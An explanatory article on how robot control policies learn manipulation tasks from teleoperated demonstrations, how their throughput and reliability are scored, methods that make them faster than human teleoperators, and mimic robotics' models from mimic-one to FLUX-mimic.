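# The November 2026 robot test in which mimic's FLUX-mimic-x worked faster than a human teleoperator

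## How robots learn tasks from people, and how their work is scored

In a November 2026 test, a robot running FLUX-mimic-x, an AI model from the Swiss company mimic robotics, completed 3.08 successful tasks per minute, while a person steering a robot remotely completed 1.83. The person was more reliable, with a success rate of 94.7 percent compared with 71.2 percent for the model.

FLUX-mimic-x is an example of physical AI, the industry's name for AI models that control robots and other machines. Traditional factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. This works well when every part has the same shape and arrives in the same place, but badly when the robot has to pick soft parts out of a bin or thread a cable that bends differently each time. For such jobs, engineers increasingly use a policy, which is a program that turns camera images and other readings into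 robot movements. The policy here is a neural network trained on recordings of people doing the job through a robot, which they steer from a distance with a controller, a glove or a second arm. This remote steering is called teleoperation, and the human competitor in tests like the one in November controls the robot the same way.

### From demonstrations to a working policy

*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by mimic and BMW, tested a robot on a car manufacturing task. The robot had to pick foam strut covers from a bin and place them in a row of slots, yellow side down. The covers lay in the bin in no particular order and changed shape when gripped. The robot had two arms with dexterous hands, a fixed camera and two cameras at the wrists.

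First, an operator guides the robot through the task while cameras record the scene and the system logs the movements, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026). Each recording is called a demonstration. *mimic-one* (Nava, Montesinos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier mimic project in which operators used either motion-capture gloves with a 3D mouse for the wrist, or an Apple Vision Pro headset that tracks hands and wrists. A robot hand has different proportions from a human hand, so software searches for the joint angles that best reproduce the position of each fingertip relative to the palm.

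For the arm, the recording keeps the position the operator commanded rather than the position the arm reached. The trained policy therefore issues the same kind of commands as the operator did, and Nava and colleagues describe it as "a drop-in replacement for the teleoperator".

In the *mimic-one* protocol, the person who records a demonstration marks it as a success or a failure, and a second person then discards recordings with unstable grasps, erratic motions or ambiguous endings. The operators also vary the scene. They move the objects and the robot's starting pose each time, include irrelevant objects in about half the recordings, and change the table, background or lighting roughly every hundred recordings. These steps seem to help. On a bread-picking task, the full method succeeded 93.3 percent of the time, while five versions that each omitted or altered one element, such as the filtering,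 succeeded 56.7 percent of the time or less.

Training then adjusts the network until, given the images and joint readings from some moment in a demonstration, it outputs roughly what the operator did next. Engineers rarely train a large policy from scratch. They usually start with a model that has already learned from a great deal of other data, called the backbone, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples from the robot and task at hand. With one hour of strut-cover demonstrations, Chisari and colleagues' policy, FLUX-mimic, succeeded in 45 percent of 40 trials. The success rate rose to 77.5 percent with two hours of demonstrations and 95 percent with eight. With 32 hours it was 92.5 percent, one success fewer out of 40, so additional demonstrations had stopped helping by then.

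Those hours are hard to collect because the robot, parts and fixtures must all be available for the recording. The policy also learned from more than those hours, since the backbone's earlier training had included video of the strut-cover task. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that it is still unknown how many hours a completely new job would take.

After training, the policy controls the robot without the operator. It runs in a loop in which the cameras take images, the policy computes movements, and the robot carries them out. Computing one movement at a time tends to make the motion jerky and let small errors accumulate, so most modern policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements predicted together. FLUX-mimic predicts chunks of 20 actions at a rate of 15 per second, or about 1.3 seconds of motion. The robot executes the first eight, which takes a little over half a second,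 and then moves on to a new chunk.

With chunking, the robot spends part of its time acting on an old image. If a cover slips just after the cameras take an image, the hand keeps closing on the spot where the cover was until a chunk based on newer images takes over. Computation adds to the delay between a camera image and the movement that responds to it, which is called latency. The faster a robot moves, the further its hand travels during that delay.

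### Two kinds of large policy

A vision-language-action model has a backbone trained on images and text, which engineers then teach to output robot movements. π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, is the one other developers most often compare their models with in the work described here. The backbone has learned what things are called and what they look like, so the policy can connect the words "strut cover" and "purple bin" to the right parts of an image. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues argue in *mimic-video* that captioned still images contain very little about how objects move, deform or react to a push, so the policy has to learn all of that from teleoperated demonstrations, the scarcest kind of training data. The argument is reasonable, but nearly all of them work at mimic, which builds the competing kind of model.

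That competing kind is the world action model (mimic's researchers say "video-action model"), which has a video-prediction model as its backbone and also outputs robot movements. To predict the next second of a clip in which a hand squeezes foam, a model needs some representation of how foam gives way. Researchers hope that demonstrations then only have to teach it which commands to send. FLUX-mimic's backbone, FLUX 3 from the company Black Forest Labs, was trained on millions of hours of video, including hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling things. Runway's *Praxis-1* is another world action model, with weights that anyone can download. *FloMo* (2026) objects that predicting whole videos forces the backbone to model details that robot control doesn't need, and proposes predicting only how the points of a scene move in three dimensions.

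Predicting video also takes a lot of computing. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), the world action model Cosmos 3 Nano beat π0.5 by 36.8 percent to 28.0 percent on RoboLab, a set of simulated tasks, but needed about 4.7 times as much processing time per second of robot motion. Black Forest Labs' own slimmed-down model needs less than half as much as π0.5 on the same type of chip, at 0.015 seconds of computing per second of motion against 0.032. This reduces the hardware needed, but latency is about the same, because the new model predicts 2.13 seconds of motion per call and π0.5 predicts 1.0, so a single call takes about 0.03 seconds for both.

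Neither kind has clearly won. On NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, the vision-language-action model BiMind v0.5 succeeded in 49.2 percent of 1,200 simulated trials and Praxis-1 in 46.2 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. General-purpose language models, a newer approach that fits neither description, can control a robot by writing code for it. They hold the top two places in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by Playground, a company that ranks robot policies. For now, though, they are too slow to compete on pace. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best of them takes about half an hour per completed task.

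### Throughput and reliability

Throughput is the number of tasks completed successfully per minute, and reliability is the share of attempts that succeed. Throughput equals attempts per minute multiplied by reliability, so a less reliable worker can still have higher throughput by making more attempts per minute.

Suppose one robot makes ten attempts a minute and succeeds at six, while another makes five attempts and succeeds at all five. The first has higher throughput, at six successes a minute against five, but lower reliability, at 60 percent against 100. Which one a factory should prefer depends on what happens after a failure. If a fumbled part just drops back into the bin, the only loss is the time spent on the attempt, which the throughput figure already accounts for. If each failure jams a fixture and someone needs 15 seconds to clear it, the first robot's four failures a minute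 take up all of that person's time, and the factory gets only one extra part a minute in return.

Real policies produce this kind of disagreement too. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four vision-language-action policies on a robot arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. NVIDIA's GR00T moved the largest share of items within 30 seconds, π0.5 had the best average time relative to a human operator, and a policy called ACT was the most likely to finish an item sooner than the human. GR00T and π0.5 were too close to separate statistically, so their order means little. ACT had more very quick successes than the others, but it did worse on the average, which also counts slow items and failures.

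Arkhangelskiy's remedy is to report a whole curve instead of one number. Let *T* be the time a policy needs for one item, and count *T* as infinite if the item ends up somewhere the robot can't recover it from, such as on the floor. The curve is then

*F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*),

the probability that the policy has finished an item by time *t*. A fast policy has a curve that climbs early, and a reliable one has a curve that ends up close to 1. The distance between the curve's final height and 1 is the rate of unrecoverable failures. When two curves cross, one policy is better for a user in a hurry and the other for a user with patience, and no single score can settle the matter.

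A success rate depends on when an attempt is stopped and whether the robot is allowed to correct its errors. Chisari and colleagues stopped a trial and counted it as failed if the robot was stuck on one stage for 30 seconds, and a longer limit might have given a higher rate. Nava and colleagues scored their three tasks both with and without allowing corrected errors, and success was 25 to 33 percentage points higher when they allowed them.

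Arkhangelskiy calculates that estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials, whereas robotics papers typically report 10 to 20 per condition. In one of Chisari and colleagues' experiments, FLUX-mimic placed strut covers successfully in all 20 trials. A policy with a true success rate of 90 percent would do the same about one time in eight.

### Why the comparison is with a teleoperator

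A teleoperator uses the same robot body as the policy, the program that controls the robot, so any difference in their performance comes from the control. Comparing the robot with a person working with bare hands would mix the effects of the body and the policy. If the person won, the cause could be a bad policy, or it could be the arm's low top speed and the fingers' clumsy grip.

*PhAIL* applies this idea strictly, using the same arm, gripper and bins for 396 runs by human teleoperators and for all the runs by the four policies. Its main score is the human's average time per item divided by the policy's. A ratio is also easier to compare between laboratories than a time in seconds, because an awkward object slows down both the person and the policy. The score leaves out the time people spend resetting the scene or rescuing the robot, so it can't be converted directly into the output of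 a production line.

"Control" here includes the equipment as well as the person. A teleoperator works through a glove or a controller, which makes most people much slower than they are with their own hands, so a policy that is faster than a teleoperator is not necessarily faster than a person working by hand.

Until recently that distinction hardly mattered, because policies were nowhere near either. In the *PhAIL* results, which Arkhangelskiy published in May 2026, teleoperators averaged 10.5 seconds per item and the two best policies about 77 seconds, roughly seven times as long, counting each unrecoverable failure as 240 seconds. The policies might have done better with more careful training, since each had only its developer's standard fine-tuning recipe and about 13 hours of demonstrations. Still, none of the four reached a fifth of the human pace on any object.

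## 2025 onwards: robots that move faster than the people who taught them

With standard training, the policies in *PhAIL* were far slower than teleoperators. Since mid-2025, several laboratories have used additional methods to make policies work faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks. This is possible partly because people work slowly when they steer a robot.

### How much teleoperation slows people down

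*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three experienced operators did ten household tasks, both with their bare hands and through a virtual-reality system that controls two robot arms. Taking a marker out of its holder, uncapping it and putting it down took 7 seconds by hand and 52 through the robot. Folding a small towel took 22 seconds by hand and 234 through the robot. Across the ten tasks, working through the robot took between 6 and 17 times as long. The operators failed in 91 of 400 attempts through the robot, compared with 3 of 400 by hand.

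Some of that gap comes from the robot's body rather than the steering, and some depends on how much the person working by hand hurries. *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026) compared seven newcomers, who controlled a robot hand with a phone strapped to the wrist, with a person working by hand at a pace suitable for teaching. Moving three objects back and forth took 74 seconds through the robot and 23 by hand, and opening an egg carton and removing the object inside took 19 seconds and 7. The robot work took only about three times as long as handwork at that gentler pace.

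Delay is one reason teleoperation is slow. A person holding an ultrasound probe can stop it as soon as the right view of a blood vessel appears, whereas a remote operator stops it slightly late. *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) gives this as the reason direct scanning found the vessels faster. Remote operators also see the scene through cameras, which makes it harder to notice that a grasp is about to fail, and they usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. In *SPARK-Remote* (2025), tasks took longer when the operator moved from beside the robot to a remote site. Adding a force glove and a force controller recovered part of the lost time and led to fewer emergency stops.

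People also become cautious when they teleoperate. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compared moving an eye-surgery instrument by hand with moving it by teleoperation. By the fourth attempt, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds by teleoperation. The teleoperators took a shorter path than the people working by hand, but they moved at a quarter of the speed and split the task into 58 movements instead of about 17. With practice, the gaps in total time and number of movements shrank, but the gap in speed did not detectably change.

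### Why a policy keeps its teacher's pace

A policy trained to imitate an operator learns how far the operator moved the robot in each short time step, often a twentieth of a second. If the operator moved it one centimetre per step, the policy will too. The policy also learns the operator's pauses. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that policies often stall at difficult moments when the experts had paused or made only tiny movements.

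Training only on the fastest recordings doesn't solve the problem. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the fastest 16,609 of 74,546 recordings, whose pace was 1.5 times the average. That policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all the recordings.

The obvious alternative is to play the movements faster, and there seems to be plenty of room to do so. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) found that operators in a standard set of simulated tasks used only a third to two thirds of the movement that the controller allowed. The controller is the low-level program that turns each commanded movement into forces at the joints.

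Even so, speeding everything up equally soon fails. In these simulations the controller moves the hand by at most 5 centimetres along each axis per step. Suppose an operator moved 3 centimetres in each of two consecutive steps. A double-speed version merges them into one command of 6 centimetres, and the controller delivers 5. The training data now contain a movement that the robot can't make, and the hand ends up short of where the policy "expects" it. In general, a merged command is safe only if

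|Σ *δ*ₜ| ≤ *Δ*max

along every axis, where the *δ*ₜ are the original movements and *Δ*max is the controller's limit.

Li and colleagues sped up demonstrations of moving a can by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3 and trained a new policy on each version. At these speeds, 30, 60 and 72 percent of commands were beyond the limit, and the policies succeeded 87, 60 and 1 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent at the original speed. In a separate test of brief speed changes, success stayed near normal until the hand had strayed 4 to 9 centimetres from its usual path. Beyond that, it was between 15 and 40 percent regardless of distance. This suggests that the policy had reached situations unlike anything in its training data, from which it only occasionally recovered. Most of these simulated policies received object positions directly, but a policy that works from camera images has the same problem,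 because a hand in an unfamiliar place produces unfamiliar images.

Objects also respond differently when a robot moves faster. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) points out that changing speed alters the accelerations and the brief contact forces, so a grasp that works slowly may knock the object away when done quickly. In one simulation, a fast-moving robot threw a can out of the workspace.

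### SAIL

That flying can comes from *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025). SAIL, short for Speed Adaptation for Imitation Learning, is a four-component system from Georgia Tech that takes a policy trained on ordinary teleoperated demonstrations and runs it faster.

One component of SAIL addresses controller lag. Teleoperation controllers are often soft, which makes steering smoother but lets the arm lag behind the commanded position by an amount that changes with speed. SAIL therefore trains the policy on the positions the arm reached and uses a stiffer controller to follow them. In contrast, *mimic-one* trains on the commanded positions. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, the policy succeeded 86 percent of the time when trained on reached positions and 31 percent when trained on commanded ones.

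A stiff controller also follows bad plans faithfully, so another component keeps successive plans consistent. SAIL's policy is a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in several passes until a sequence of movements remains. Each time it plans, it could choose a different route from the one the arm is already on, which makes the arm jerk. SAIL steers the new plan towards the end of the old one by changing the network's noise estimate to

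*ε* = *ε*₀ + *w*(*ε*₁ − *ε*₀),

where *ε*₀ is the estimate without the old plan, *ε*₁ is the estimate with it, and *w* sets the strength of the steering. If the arm is too far from its intended position, typically more than 2 centimetres, the old plan no longer fits the situation and SAIL sets *w* to zero. Removing this component cost only 2 to 7 percentage points of success in simulation.

SAIL also flags the parts of a demonstration where the path is intricate or the gripper opens or closes, and the robot switches from a fast setting to a slow one for them. Without this slowdown, success on the nut task fell from 86 to 64 percent, but the robot's speed rose from 1.18 to 3.01 times the demonstrators' pace. SAIL's own throughput score, which subtracts a penalty for failures, was higher on that task without the slowdown.

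The last component handles latency. The robot continues with its old action chunk while the policy computes the next one, and then drops whatever has become outdated. This puts a limit on speed, because a robot that moves too fast runs out of movements before the new chunk arrives. The time per step must exceed

*D* / (*H* − *C*),

where *D* is the delay, *H* is the number of steps in a chunk and *C* is the number reserved for keeping the plans consistent. With 32 steps, 4 of them reserved, and a delay of 0.28 seconds, each step must last more than 0.01 seconds. If the demonstrations used steps of 0.05 seconds, the robot can't go beyond five times their pace.

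In simulation, SAIL lifted a cube at 3.98 times the demonstrators' pace and never failed. It moved cans at 3.2 times their pace with a success rate of 92 percent, compared with 97 percent for the policy at normal speed. On the other three simulated tasks, its success rate stayed within four percentage points of the normal-speed rate. However, Arachchige and colleagues had removed the simulated arm's torque limits so that they wouldn't limit its speed, which isn't possible with a physical arm.

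The tests on real robots compared SAIL with a plain policy set to run at five times normal speed, on seven tasks with ten runs each. In the table below, pace is the average duration of a demonstration divided by the average duration of a successful run. The last column is SAIL's pace multiplied by its success rate, which gives a rough throughput relative to the teleoperator if failed runs take as long as successful ones and the teleoperator never fails.

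| Task | Sped-up policy: success | Sped-up policy: pace | SAIL: success | SAIL: pace | SAIL: pace × success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 10% | 1.85 | 40% | 1.76 | 0.70 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 90% | 2.34 | 70% | 3.26 | 2.28 |
| Putting a bowl in an oven | 90% | 2.26 | 100% | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 10% | 2.08 | 30% | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Plating fruit | 60% | 1.66 | 80% | 2.67 | 2.14 |
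| Packing rubber chicken breasts | 40% | 1.25 | 90% | 2.30 | 2.07 |
| Serving a peach with two arms | 40% | 1.43 | 70% | 2.39 | 1.67 |

By this estimate, SAIL beat its teachers on five of the seven tasks and lost to them on cups and T-shirts, where it failed too often. The headline gain of 3.2 times comes from whiteboard wiping, the only task on which SAIL was less reliable than the plain policy. The difference was only two runs, with ten runs per task. Arachchige and colleagues suspect the stiff controller handled constant contact with the board poorly. There was also no real-robot test at normal speed, so it isn't clear how much the extra speed reduced reliability.

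### Editing the demonstrations

Other laboratories change the demonstrations before training. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) estimates how varied the possible actions are at each moment. The task probably needs precision where only a narrow range of actions will work, so the method speeds up those parts of the demonstration less than the rest. The resulting policies were up to three times as fast, and their success rates held steady or rose.

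Li and colleagues doubt that precision is the right criterion. When they tried this rule in their simulations, it did worse than speeding up randomly chosen steps. It compressed fast movements through open space the most, but the operator was already close to the controller's limit there. Their own rule ignores precision and merges consecutive movements as long as their sum stays within that limit, with at most two merged at a time in the main test. With it, the can policy's success rate rose from 92 to 96 percent and its successful runs shortened from 110 steps to 92. On a much harder task, hanging up a tool, the success rate rose from 16 to 24 percent and successful runs shortened from 536 steps to 339.

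Moon and colleagues take the pace from faster people instead. They trained a network on two large collections of recordings, one from teleoperation and one from people moving a gripper directly with their hands. Given a path, the network predicts how fast someone holding the gripper would move along each part of it. The new time at which the robot reaches a point *s* on the path is then

*t*(*s*) = ∫₀ˢ d*s*′ / *v*(*s*′),

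where *v* is the predicted speed. Distance along the path doesn't increase while the robot is standing still, so the pauses in the recording disappear.

On 120 simulated tasks, a policy trained on the retimed recordings succeeded 60.8 percent of the time at 2.4 times normal speed. The ordinary policy, sped up uniformly to about the same pace, succeeded 53 percent of the time. On a real robot, the retimed policy stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02, and both versions succeeded in 29 of 30 runs.

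SAIL had needed 14.71 seconds for the same kind of cup pyramid, on a different robot. Much of that difference did not come from retiming, since Moon and colleagues' policy took less than half as long as SAIL even without it. They had recorded their cup demonstrations with a handheld gripper.

A robot can also adjust its speed during a task. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a policy that generates movements at several speeds and a controller that selects one based on the robot's motion limits and the task.

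### Practising on the robot

A policy that only imitates has little reason to find a better way of doing the task. Reinforcement learning lets it practise, and rewards it when it succeeds. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, applied this to a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Retraining the whole model on a robot would take too long, so they left it unchanged and trained two small networks that read a compact summary of its internal state. One network, the critic, estimates the value *Q* of an action chunk. The other, the actor, adjusts the chunk *ã* that the large model proposes into a new chunk *a* so as to maximise

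*Q*(*x*, *a*) − *β*‖*a* − *ã*‖²,

where *x* is the current situation. The second term keeps the actor close to the original proposal. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and a success counts for less the later it comes, which favours speed.

Xu and colleagues trained the small networks on four tasks, using 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data for each. On the two easier tasks, plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable, the robot became about three times as fast in the hardest phase. Half of its Ethernet insertions were faster than all the teleoperated demonstrations. Under the original policy, the robot had often touched the port, backed off and tried again. After training, it pushed the plug straight in, and if the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggled it slightly, a behavior that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

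The gain applies to a phase of 5 to 20 seconds within a task of 30 to 120 seconds. If a robot does 15 seconds of a one-minute task three times as fast, the whole task still takes 50 seconds. RECAP, which retrains the entire model, has a broader effect. Xu and colleagues report that it more than doubled throughput on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

### Moving while computing

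Many policies also lose time because the robot stops after each action chunk to wait for the next, which a teleoperator would not do. Computing the next chunk while the robot is still moving removes the pause, but by the time that chunk is ready, the robot has left the position shown in the image. *VLASH* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a cause of unstable motion. The new chunk may also conflict with the old one, for example by sending the arm below an obstacle that it has already started to pass over.

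Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) solve this with real-time chunking, described in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. If computing the new chunk takes 0.1 seconds and the robot carries out 50 actions per second, it carries out five more actions from the old chunk in the meantime. The method fixes those five in advance and generates the rest of the new chunk to continue from them, with the old chunk's influence fading over the later steps. The robot made the same movement 20 percent faster than with stop-and-wait, and could still light a match with delays of more than 0.3 seconds.

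The method requires extra computing. *React When You Need To* (2026) describes a successor that avoids this by simulating the delays during training, so the policy learns to continue from fixed actions by itself. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) applies the same overlap of moving and computing to world action models, the kind mimic builds.

### Better control or fewer handicaps

Most of the speed gained by editing demonstrations comes from time that the operator had left unused. Li and colleagues also applied their rule to program-generated demonstrations, but it could speed these up by only 10 to 14 percent because they already used about 95 percent of the controller's limit.

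Moon and colleagues' network provides a rough estimate of how much remote steering itself slows people down. When it retimed teleoperated paths to the pace of people holding a gripper, the arm typically moved 1.57 times as fast near grasps and releases and 1.28 times as fast in between. Zhou and colleagues found a far larger difference, 6 to 17 times, between teleoperation and bare hands. The tasks and people were different, but Moon and colleagues' factors are probably smaller because the people they recorded still had to work with a gripper. If so, much of the bare-hands advantage comes from having fingers, and a policy can't gain that part by removing the operator's hesitations.

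Better control mainly affects how much unused time a robot can cut without failing. With the same policy trained on the original timing, Moon and colleagues' controller folded the towel in 29 of 30 runs, while a standard controller managed 4. On the cups, where both controllers worked, theirs saved only about half a second out of six and a half. Real-time chunking removes a delay that a teleoperator never had, so it helps the policy match a teleoperator's speed rather than exceed it.

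The Ethernet plug is the clearest case of a policy controlling the robot better than its teacher, because the robot learned to wiggle the plug, which the operators hadn't shown it. But an operator who could feel the plug catch might have found the same technique.

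## June 2025 to November 2026: mimic's models, from a robot hand to FLUX-mimic

mimic robotics, the company behind FLUX-mimic-x, started with robot hands. It grew out of the Soft Robotics Lab at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, and became a spin-off in 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. It builds hands that fit on conventional industrial arms, along with the policies that control them. Sacra's company profile, *mimic robotics*, lists investments of $2.5 million in May 2024 and $16 million in November 2025.

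The first policy mimic published learned about movement almost entirely from teleoperated demonstrations. Its later policies learn much of this from video, which is cheaper to collect.

### mimic-one: a new hand and a small policy

*mimic-one*, which Nava and colleagues published in June 2025, pairs a new hand with a fairly small policy. The hand has 20 joints but only 16 degrees of freedom, because some joints move together. Tendons pull the fingers, soft silicone covers the gripping surfaces, and the hand can lift more than 7 kilograms. Its fingers spread and its thumb reaches across the palm, much like a person's, which makes the hand easier to teleoperate. It cannot sense touch, so the policy has to infer the state of a grip from camera images and joint positions.

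The policy is a diffusion policy, the same type that SAIL speeds up. It takes images from three cameras and produces a plan for 3.2 seconds of movement by removing noise in 16 passes. The robot carries out about the first 0.7 seconds and then switches to a newer plan. Only the image-processing part of the network was pretrained, and it came from a model that matches pictures with captions.

The policy doesn't predict where the hand should be in the room. It predicts how far the hand should move from its current position, as measured from the hand's own point of view. The position sent to the arm is then

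*p*target = *p*now + *R*now *d*,

where *p*now is the hand's measured position, *R*now is its orientation and *d* is the predicted displacement. If a loaf of bread lies 20 centimetres in front of the palm, *d* is the same wherever on the table this happens, so the policy doesn't have to learn each location separately. The starting point has to be the measured position rather than a commanded one, because measured positions are what the policy receives as input. Two of the five weaker versions on the bread-picking task differed from the full method only in this respect. One predicted positions in the room, and the other measured displacements from the wrong starting point.

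Nava and colleagues tested three tasks, with a separate policy for each. The robot put bread into a box in 93.3 percent of attempts, sorted bottles into a rack in 75 percent, and inserted batteries in 37.5 percent. Excluding attempts in which the robot corrected an error, the success rates were about 67, 42 and 12.5 percent. In one bottle attempt, for example, the hand turned the bottle after grasping it so that it would fit into the slot.

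Operators partly taught the robot this self-correction, though the paper calls it "emergent". After training a first policy, they noted its typical failures, such as missed grasps, slipping objects and misaligned parts. They then placed the robot in those situations and recorded themselves recovering. Leaving out these recordings was another of the five changes that made the policy much worse at the bread task.

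More demonstrations also helped a great deal. Success on the bread task was only 22.5 percent with a fifth of the full dataset, which contained 1,830 successful recordings. Battery insertion had 1,192 successful recordings, and attempts still failed more often than they succeeded.

Nava and colleagues also write that performance is "fundamentally upper-bounded by the teleoperator's skill". That holds for plain imitation, but retiming and reinforcement learning methods from other laboratories have since shown that the teleoperator's skill doesn't limit the robot's speed.

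### mimic-video: turning a predicted video into movement

Pai and colleagues posted *mimic-video* in December 2025 and published it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026. To reduce the cost of demonstrations, their method splits robot control into two parts. A video model predicts how the scene should look over the next few seconds if the task goes well. A smaller network, the action decoder, predicts which movements would change the scene that way.

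The video model is Cosmos-Predict2, an open model from NVIDIA with 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The action decoder has about 500 million. Both learn by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method in *mimic-one*. For the decoder, training starts with an action chunk *a* from a demonstration and some random noise *ε*, and mixes them in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

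*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*a* + *tε*.

The network receives the mixture and has to predict *ε* − *a*, the direction that leads from the correct action to the noise. Training minimises the average squared error

E‖*v*(*a*ₜ, *q*, *h*) − (*ε* − *a*)‖²,

where *v* is the network's prediction, *q* is the robot's joint readings and *h* is a set of internal values from the video model. The network also receives the noise levels.

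Suppose the correct movement is 0.2, the noise is 1.0, and *t* is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.6 and the right prediction is 0.8. Subtracting half of 0.8 from 0.6 gives 0.2, the correct movement. When the robot is working, the correct movement is unknown, so the decoder starts from pure noise and subtracts a small fraction of its prediction at each step until it has a usable action chunk.

The video model works the same way with frames instead of actions. Generating a full video at every step would take far too long, so Pai and colleagues stop the model early. It receives five recent frames, a written instruction and pure noise in place of the future frames. It processes them once, up to its nineteenth layer, and the decoder reads the internal values *h* at that point. The model never produces a picture of the future, but *h* contains enough information about what will happen next for the decoder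 to produce three seconds of movement.

On a set of simulated tasks called SIMPLER, the policy got its best average result from a barely started video prediction, and it did worse when the model finished more of the video. Pai and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the decoder is trained only on internal values computed from real recordings, so small mistakes in a finished generated video can mislead it, whereas the noise in a barely started one hides them. The second is that the model has little left to change when a video is nearly finished, so its internal values carry less information about what is going to move.

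A second test supports the latter explanation. Even when the decoder received values from real future frames instead of generated ones, its errors were smallest when the frames were partly noisy and rose sharply as the frames became clean.

To find out how much of the difficulty lies in predicting and how much in moving, Pai and colleagues gave the decoder values from an expert's actual video of the task instead of the model's prediction. The success rate became almost perfect, even with a video model that had no extra training on robot footage. A robot couldn't normally work this way, because the video would have to exist before the robot did the task. But the result suggests that turning a good prediction into movement is the easy part, and that better video models should lead directly to better policies.

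Training has two stages. First, the video model gets extra training on footage of the robot. Then it stays fixed, or frozen, while the decoder learns from scratch. Only the second stage needs recordings that include the robot's commands.

### Ten times less data, but far more computing

The paper's best-known claim is that *mimic-video* needs a tenth as much data as a vision-language-action model. The claim comes from tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Pai and colleagues trained the same kind of decoder on their video model and on PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text. With five demonstrations per task, the video version matched the best result the PaliGemma version reached with any amount of data. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded 77 percent of the time.

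This comparison isolates the effect of the backbone well, but the paper's "π0.5-style" model was trained differently from the real π0.5. Physical Intelligence trained the original on large amounts of data from many robots, while this version started from an ordinary image-and-text model and was trained only on the benchmark's own demonstrations. On the full LIBERO data, *mimic-video* averaged 93.9 percent and the π0.5-style model 85.9. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that did have broad robot training, reached 96.9.

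The second claim is that training converges twice as fast, measured in training updates. But each update takes much more computing with video, about 3.8 quadrillion calculations for *mimic-video* compared with 55 trillion for the rival, or roughly 69 times as many. Even with half as many updates, training the decoder would take about 35 times as much computing. Pai and colleagues acknowledge that they are trading computing for data, which is sensible if an operator's hour costs more than a computer's.

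The physical tests used two arms with mimic's hands. In one task the robot moved a package onto a running conveyor belt, and in the other it put a measuring tape into a box and placed the box on the belt. There were 54 attempts at each. *mimic-video* succeeded in 92.6 percent of the package attempts and 72.2 percent of the tape attempts. A policy similar to the one in *mimic-one*, trained separately for each task, succeeded in 74.1 and 42.6 percent, even though it had images from wrist cameras and *mimic-video* used only one fixed camera.

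The decoders learned these tasks from 1 hour 33 minutes and 2 hours 14 minutes of demonstrations, after the video model had trained on a broader 200-hour collection. Neither the tenfold saving nor the demonstration times include this earlier training.

Latency was the biggest problem for fast work. Computing one action chunk took 1.3 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and 0.47 seconds on an H200, a data-centre chip. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 65 centimetres in 1.3 seconds. The robot could keep moving during the computation, since each chunk covered three seconds, but it couldn't respond quickly if an object slipped.

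### FLUX-mimic: a backbone trained for the purpose

In July 2026, mimic announced FLUX-mimic, which uses FLUX 3 in place of NVIDIA's video model. FLUX 3 comes from Black Forest Labs, a company known for its image generators, and learns from images, video and audio together. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) argues that each kind of recording adds information the others lack, because a sound has to fit the impact that caused it and a motion has to fit the weight of the object.

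According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic*, video prediction accounts for more than 95 percent of the computing used in training, because a chunk of robot actions contains far fewer numbers than a second of video. Black Forest Labs therefore expected that FLUX 3 could learn to predict actions without getting worse at video. In a large training run, people's ratings of its videos fell by up to 10 percent after actions were added, but recovered fully after 3,500 training steps. These ratings don't measure how good the actions were.

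The training method, Self-Flow, matters for robots because the action decoder reads the backbone's internal values rather than its finished videos. A model can generate convincing videos while storing what it knows in a form that a small decoder can't easily use. Self-Flow tries to improve that form during training. It covers random parts of a clip with more noise and the rest with less. One copy of the network, the student, receives this uneven version. A second copy, the teacher, receives the whole clip at the lower noise level. The student has to predict how to remove the noise, and its early layers also have to reproduce the teacher's internal values. Chisari and colleagues write the combined objective as

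*L*pretrain = *L*video + *λ* *L*rep,

where *L*video is the error in removing noise, *L*rep is the mismatch with the teacher, and *λ* sets the weight of the second part. The teacher is a running average of the student, so the method doesn't need a separate model to learn from.

In Black Forest Labs' simulated robot tests, a model trained with Self-Flow reached the same success rate as one trained without it in half as many training steps. Black Forest Labs says FLUX-mimic combines this gain with the tenfold saving from *mimic-video*, but reports no test of the two effects together. Fewer training steps also don't necessarily mean fewer demonstrations.

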